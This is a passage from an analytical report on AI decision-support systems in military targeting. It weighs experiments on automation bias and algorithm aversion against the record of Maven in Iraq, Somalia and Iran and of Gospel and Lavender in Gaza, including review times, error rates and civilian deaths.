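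A survey experiment also leaves out much of a real operations room, such as a queue of several hundred targets, a night without sleep and a superior asking why the list is moving slowly. Another reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether participants acted differently because they knew researchers were watching. Being watched would probably lower approval for both sources, but it could also widen the gap if participants thought approving a machine's target would look worse.

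The West Point cadets treated AI and human advice about equally, so being in the military doesn't seem to produce the aversion by itself. But those cadets were identifying aircraft and didn't have to weigh civilian deaths.

### Has anyone shown automation bias in targeting?

Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars often assume people will defer to AI targeting recommendations so much that human judgement becomes little more than a formality. He thinks they have repeated this claim so often that it risks being accepted without battlefield evidence. They also tend to overlook algorithm aversion, which he expects in high-risk decisions.

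The concern is common. Johnson, in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, lists automation bias and over-reliance among the ways decision support could undermine human moral agency. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* discusses how cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort oversight. These are reasons to investigate, but they don't establish how often officers approve bad targets.

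However, there is some experimental evidence. In the artillery task and Holbrook's drone task, bad advice led some participants to make errors they would probably have avoided without it. Those experiments mostly tested students and other civilians, so Shereshevsky's complaint is fair if it concerns trained personnel approving strikes.

Critics of Israel's targeting in Gaza reply that the number and speed of decisions matter more than an officer's attitude to any one of them. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion article for +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that when officers approve targets in seconds, a human signature is little evidence of who is being killed, or why. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) repeats the testimony of an Israeli intelligence officer who spent about 20 seconds on a target proposed by a system called Lavender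 and felt like a "stamp of approval". The Israeli military disputes this account and says that analysts must independently investigate each suggestion before an authorised officer approves it.

If the testimony is accurate, the officer did very little checking, but the testimony doesn't explain why. The officer may have trusted the system too much, lacked time to do more, or followed a procedure that required no more. Only the first is automation bias. The remedy depends on the cause, because training officers to be sceptical won't help much if their commanders allow them only 20 seconds.

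A high tempo could weaken oversight even when officers are sceptical. Someone who works for ten hours can spend 12 minutes on each of 50 targets but only 72 seconds on each of 500. At that pace, even an officer who doubts every recommendation has no time to telephone a source or watch a building for an hour. The Israeli experiments and the testimony could therefore both be right. People may trust software less than they trust an analyst and still approve many of its mistakes when there are too many targets to check.

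Aversion also does little to offset a large increase in recommendations. If approval falls from 90% to 80% but the software proposes ten times as many targets, the number of approved strikes rises almost ninefold. A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors either. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة إسرائيلية* ("Israeli study") reports a hypothetical calculation by Yagil Levy and a colleague at the Open University of Israel. If AI made 90% fewer errors per target but the army attacked 300 times as many targets, there would still be 30 times as many wrong identifications.

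Shereshevsky shares the concern about scale and considers it a more profound risk than automation bias. He compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with software that finds 50 a day, more than 180 times as many. The laws of war permit armed forces to attack lawful targets but don't require them to attack every one. In the past, a shortage of identified targets helped keep armies from attacking nearly as much as the law allowed. He and Yuval Shany argue in an article that software removes that restraint, so destruction could grow enormously even if officers judge every strike correctly.

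One of their proposals is to presume that a software-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define and that stricter limits could encourage defenders to hide more of their forces among civilians. He says that this part of his case is theoretical, and he leaves open whether an army without such software would cause much less destruction in a bitter urban war.

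Researchers could settle part of the dispute by asking officers to review either 10 or 100 proposed strikes in an hour. They would include a known number of wrong proposals and randomly attribute each proposal to software or an analyst. If officers with the longer list missed more errors, and the increase was the same for both sources, workload would be the likely cause. If the increase was larger for proposals attributed to software, that would be good evidence of automation bias under pressure.

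### Shoot or hold fire

The Australian experiments concerned a gunner's decision and used video in which the right answer was known. They began with a pilot study at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, with seed funding from its AI Hub. In *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield*, Molloy, Huybers and colleagues (2023) describe the pilot as a study of the choice "to shoot or not to shoot" with help from vision AI, software that detects and labels objects on a screen. They also warn that such software can fail if someone paints a weapon an unusual colour.

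The pilot suggested that labels had some influence on moral decisions, but its researchers wanted a more controlled test. The Australian Army funded the follow-up, which Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. The participants were 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy, most in their third year, and only four reported combat experience.

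Each cadet played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team from a shelter 500 metres away. Cadets learned in the briefing that some civilians in the area carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not identify an enemy. The gunner was allowed to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In each of 12 clips lasting about 20 seconds, a person appeared and eventually produced an object, and the cadet could click to shoot or let the clip end.

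In half of the clips, a person in military or civilian clothing produced a rifle or a camera. In the other half, a man or a woman produced a gun or a phone. The researchers counted shooting as correct if the object was a weapon and holding fire as correct if it was not. A clip could have correct labels, wrong labels or none. The labels named what was on the screen but did not recommend shooting, so they were closer to the information aids in the artillery task than to its recommended pairings.

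The first 54 cadets saw clear video. Because the labels had no effect on them, the researchers made the video darker and blurrier for another 27 cadets, expecting them to need more help.

| Right decisions | Clear video | Dark, blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No labels | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong labels | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| All clips | 77.6% | 69.4% |

The percentages in the first three rows almost certainly cover both settings, because cadets made errors in 38.9% of the rifle-and-camera clips with clear video and 51.0% of those with blurred video. The paper, however, presents these rows as results for the rifle-and-camera clips alone.

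Labels were not statistically significant in any of the four models that Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues fitted, but an effect of several percentage points, which would matter a great deal on a battlefield, could easily have gone undetected. If a third of the decisions fell under each type of label, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between correct and wrong labels is roughly −5 to +11 percentage points with clear video and −15 to +10 with blurred video.

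### Too quick to fire

The object in the person's hand made much more difference. In the model for clear video, when the person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, a cadet had a 94% chance of deciding correctly if the person held a rifle but only 32% if the person held a camera. The cadet would therefore shoot the person with the camera about two-thirds of the time. With blurred video, the chance of a correct decision about the camera fell to 20%. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape.

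They nevertheless conclude that cadets tended to hesitate before shooting. They report that with clear video, cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% when they should have shot, which contradicts the camera result. The numbers fit that result if 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire were right, and 68.9% of the shots were. In that case, cadets fired in about 68% of the clips, although only half showed a weapon, and their main problem was being too quick to shoot. A correct label on the camera could have helped them.

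### Why the labels made so little difference

Cadets had good reason to ignore the labels, which were wrong as often as they were right. The researchers had also told them that labels could be wrong, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. The Australian results therefore can't show whether cadets would reject labels that are usually right. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest a reliability of 80% for future experiments.

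Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that people also tend to prefer what they see for themselves to second-hand information. Unlike Holbrook's participants, the cadets could keep watching while they decided. Some cadets found the 20-second clips too long and felt no urgency. By contrast, an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name from a database may be judging phone records and movements, which nobody can assess at a glance.

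After each labelled clip, cadets said how the labels had affected them. With clear video, 51.8% said that correct labels had made no difference, 29.1% that they had helped and 19.1% that they had had a negative effect. With blurred video, 37.7% said that correct labels had helped, and 45.2% that wrong labels had had a negative effect. Cadets therefore felt that the labels influenced them more when the video was blurred, although their decisions didn't clearly show this. Their confidence was no guide to accuracy either, because it stayed high when they were wrong and was higher with blurred video than with clear video.

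### Felt responsibility

Dobos and colleagues discuss "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly to avoid guilt if things go wrong. Someone who shoots because the software labelled an object a rifle can blame it or the commanders who supplied it. People who expect to share the blame may also take less care over the decision.

The experiment didn't measure how responsible cadets felt. They rated only whether they had made the right decision and how the labels had affected it. Many wrote afterwards that humans should keep oversight of critical decisions, but that opinion about policy doesn't show how they would feel after shooting a photographer. The experiment was also a poor setting for moral buffering, since a cadet who ignores the labels can hardly blame them. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend giving future participants a more vivid account of the consequences,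 to see whether they rely more on AI or shift blame to it.

The field study *Robots in the moral loop* offers a small hint that people can take advice and still feel that the decision is theirs. Participants who agreed with the robot adviser gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives, but they may have come up with those reasons after deciding to follow the advice. Ratings of responsibility collected only after a mistake would have the same weakness, because a participant might blame the software without having relied on it. To find out whether moral buffering makes people careless, researchers would also have to measure how long participants examined the evidence before they fired.

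## Maven, Gospel and Lavender: target recommendation systems in use

Armed forces approve strikes with the help of software that recommends targets. The United States used its Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran, and Israel used systems called Gospel and Lavender in Gaza. Neither country has published how many wrong recommendations its officers accepted or caught, so the public record consists mostly of figures for speed and volume, accounts by users, and counts of civilian deaths.

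### From sensor data to an approved strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to get software that would point analysts to objects worth examining in drone video. At the time, analysts might spend 16 hours a day watching this video for small signs of a threat. The Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, combines the software's detections with other intelligence on one screen.

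*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the functions that such systems share. The table applies them to a made-up case, an object that may be an enemy missile launcher.

| Step | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Puts drone video, satellite images, radar tracks and reports on one map | Which sources to use |
| Detect | Marks an object that may be a launcher | Whether it is one |
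| Prioritise | Ranks it among other likely threats | Whether to propose it as a target |
| Match | Suggests units that could hit it | Which unit and weapon to use |
| Approve | Displays the information gathered so far | Whether to strike |
| Send | Writes the order and transmits it to the unit | Whether to call off the strike if something changes |

The US position is that people keep the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. This arrangement is management by consent, with several people consenting at different steps.

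Several people can approve a target without each of them checking it. Suppose three people review a target in turn, and each would catch 40% of errors alone. If they check independently, together they catch 78% (1 − 0.6³). If the second and third assume that the first has already checked, the total may stay close to 40%.

The early steps also answer narrower questions than the last one. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a case from the 2019 US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, but the detection did not establish who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected.

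### Capacity and minutes per target

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that in 2022, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps showed this in exercises, where a wrong target harms nobody, and the comparison covers staff and output but not errors. Other military technology also improved in those 19 years, so Maven may not account for the whole reduction in staff.

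GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives more recent figures from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven. Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards.

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told Congress in May 2026 that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran "in just weeks" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

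If 20 reviewers each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have a combined 14,400 minutes a day for review.

| Targets per day | Where the number comes from | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Capacity with language models | 2.9 minutes |
| 1,000 | Capacity without them | 14.4 minutes |
| About 310 | 13,000 strikes spread over six weeks | About 46 minutes |
| About 173 | 13,000 strikes spread over the 75 days from the start of the war to Stanley's statement | About 83 minutes |

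The 5,000 figure is a capacity, not an observed workload, and the 20 reviewers are an assumption. On average, actual strikes were far below that capacity. But the last two rows probably understate the workload, because officers also had to review targets that were never struck, and a target may need more than one review.

Official claims about speed are hard to compare. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the intelligence agency responsible for Maven's computer vision, said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). That rate, equal to 24,000 a day, fits Manson's figures only if the two were counting different things. Whitworth's total included targets that the software dismissed. Stanley describes targeting timelines shrinking from "days into seconds" in one paragraph and the time needed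 to synchronise targeting shrinking from "weeks to hours" in another. The seconds may refer to a single step and the hours to the whole process, but neither figure measures how long a person spends checking a target.

Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. As with any agreement rate, judging whether this shows automation bias requires knowing how many of the recommendations were wrong.

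Air Force Times puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, and Airwars reports that it can drop below 30% in desert terrain where weather changes the landscape. These rates don't measure what share of strikes hit the wrong target, because identifying objects is an early step. But a reviewer who accepts every detection will pass many mistakes on to later steps.

### The war with Iran and the Minab school

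Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). A source told The Independent that Claude helped staff get through intelligence reports faster but did not decide what to strike.

On 28 February, in the opening hours of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Reported death tolls range from over 165 to at least 175, and most of the dead were children. According to Klare, US officials told the New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Outdated intelligence probably led to the strike, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Top US intelligence officials set to testify about Iran war*.

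AI's part in the strike is much less clear. In March, Democratic members of Congress sent the defence secretary a letter, quoted by Common Dreams, asking whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Former military officials later told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had supplied Maven with stale data. In September, three senators asked inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that their letter relied on public reports of an AI platform using outdated data and did not independently establish the failure.

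The former officials' account would explain where the error began, but not why nobody stopped it. If Maven displayed the site as military because of an old record, an officer who reviewed the target in Maven would have seen the same record. Recent imagery or the date of the record might have exposed the mistake. It is not publicly established whether Maven proposed the school, what the reviewers saw or how long they looked.

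Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not have enough detail about the campaign to know whether a person was always involved in approving strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* quotes one senator as saying there was "no reason to believe" AI had any part in targeting in the war, though she wanted this confirmed. Her remarks are hard to reconcile with Stanley's statement.

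The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a congressional hearing on 16 September titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was a poor source on how officers review targets.

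A better source would be the report proposed in Ansari's *Report on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conduct of Military Strikes* (2026). This amendment, drafted in June, would require the Pentagon to describe in detail how it used AI in strikes on Iran between 28 February and 10 June.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Researchers can't determine whether Maven makes targeting more accurate without knowing which strikes used it, and the US military may not know either. One night in February 2024, it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, said computer vision had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that it had killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, that night. When Airwars and The Independent asked about his death, a spokesperson first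 said there was no indication that AI had played any part, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those the technology officer had described.

Shabibi therefore compared periods instead of individual strikes. He used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years on either side of Maven's arrival there in December 2017. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from the other figures.

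| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike, at least | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

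The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If 1 in 7 means 9 of the 64 strikes and 1 in 5 means 31 of the 153, a simple test of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.28.

Both increases have other explanations. In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which gave commanders more freedom to carry out airstrikes (The War Horse, *The surge nobody's talking about*). Before then, they had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

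The looser rules took effect more than eight months before Maven, so they also cover part of the "before" period. Splitting the records at both dates would be more informative. If strikes and deaths per strike jumped in the spring of 2017 and hardly changed in December, the rules would be the more likely cause. A jump in December would point towards Maven, although the numbers would be small. According to Amnesty International, a single strike on 6 December 2017 killed five civilians, equal to a fifth of the deaths in the whole earlier period.

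The records have limits. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. If monitors looked harder in later years, they would have found more deaths for that reason alone. The page also gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007 from declared or likely US actions, fewer than the 104 Shabibi counted over four years, probably because he included strikes with weaker evidence of US responsibility. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites a broader Airwars count of at least 134 alleged deaths in Trump's first term alone.

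The military's own count is far lower, and too small to support any comparison. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020).

Palantir responded to the 2026 analysis in general terms, calling its technology critical to protecting civilians in war. The published article contains no Pentagon response. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. That conclusion is fair, but the comparison doesn't show that Maven increased harm either. The rise in strikes fits Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster. Shereshevsky considers this risk of scale more serious than automation bias.

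### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates people by their apparent links to Hamas and other armed groups. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that its targeting system had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 fighting in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year before that. He said the military attacked half of the targets the system produced in that fighting. This proportion isn't evidence of how carefully officers checked the targets, because they may have rejected the rest as wrong or not had time to attack them.

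Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 people as potential targets, according to Airwars. The intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. At that rate, fifty targets would take less than 17 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would allow more than nine minutes for each. If his account is accurate, the number of targets alone doesn't explain such short checks. He may have had other duties, or needed to approve a strike before the target moved.

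Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender in an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. His sources told him that they mainly checked whether the target was a man, and that the military knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would contain about 3,700 errors.

An accuracy of 90% does not justify a 20-second check. Suppose a ten-minute check would reveal half of the errors. That check is worth making, by the formula in the section on simulated command posts, if the officer would spend more than 200 minutes to avoid killing the wrong person. The calculation leaves out the military harm caused by delay, but that harm would have to be very great to reverse the result for every name on the list.

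The Israeli military told The Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. The military says that analysts must investigate each target independently.

Both accounts could be partly true, because the military described what analysts were supposed to do, while Abraham's anonymous sources described what they said happened, mainly in the early weeks of the war. Even if Lavender is officially a database, it functions as a recommendation system if officers treat a high rating as sufficient grounds for a strike.

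The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that senior officers in the military had debated whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny and how good the resulting intelligence was. The military maintained that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. Both claims could be tested against records of how long each analyst spent reviewing recommendations, which sources they opened and how often they rejected a name, but the military has not published any.

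The Israeli survey experiments can't fill this gap, because they did not measure what an officer does with a live list.

### What the rules ask of the operator

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the laws of war and their rules of engagement. Trained operators must also be able to understand the interface and see the system's status. The directive sets no minimum review time and no standard for how many errors an operator should catch.

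The directive may not apply to Maven. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Maven recommends a target, and a separate weapon strikes it after a person approves. On this reading, software can shape almost everything the person knows about a target without counting as part of a weapon.

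The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes functions that identify targets, point them out to an operator and rank them, so the directive would cover both Maven and the missile if they counted as a single system. Covering Maven might not change much in practice, because an officer who approves every strike could already formally meet the requirement for human judgement. A rule for decision support would have to specify what the officer must check.

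International rules could leave the same gap. Bot Mutiny reports that countries meeting at the United Nations in November 2026 were considering whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The definition under discussion covers only a single system that both selects a target and strikes it, so it would exclude Maven.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. The State Department's description explicitly includes decision support systems as well as weapons. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use military AI, and those who approve its use, to understand what it can and can't do. The training should enable them to judge when to rely on a system and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and it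 sets no test of whether the training works.

Training would have to keep pace with a rapidly growing number of users. Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, and Stanley put the number at over 50,000 in May 2026. He did not say how many had received training. For GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, he reported more than 1.2 million users and training for more than 30,000 people, or about 2.5% of the number of users. He did not say whether that training covered automation bias.
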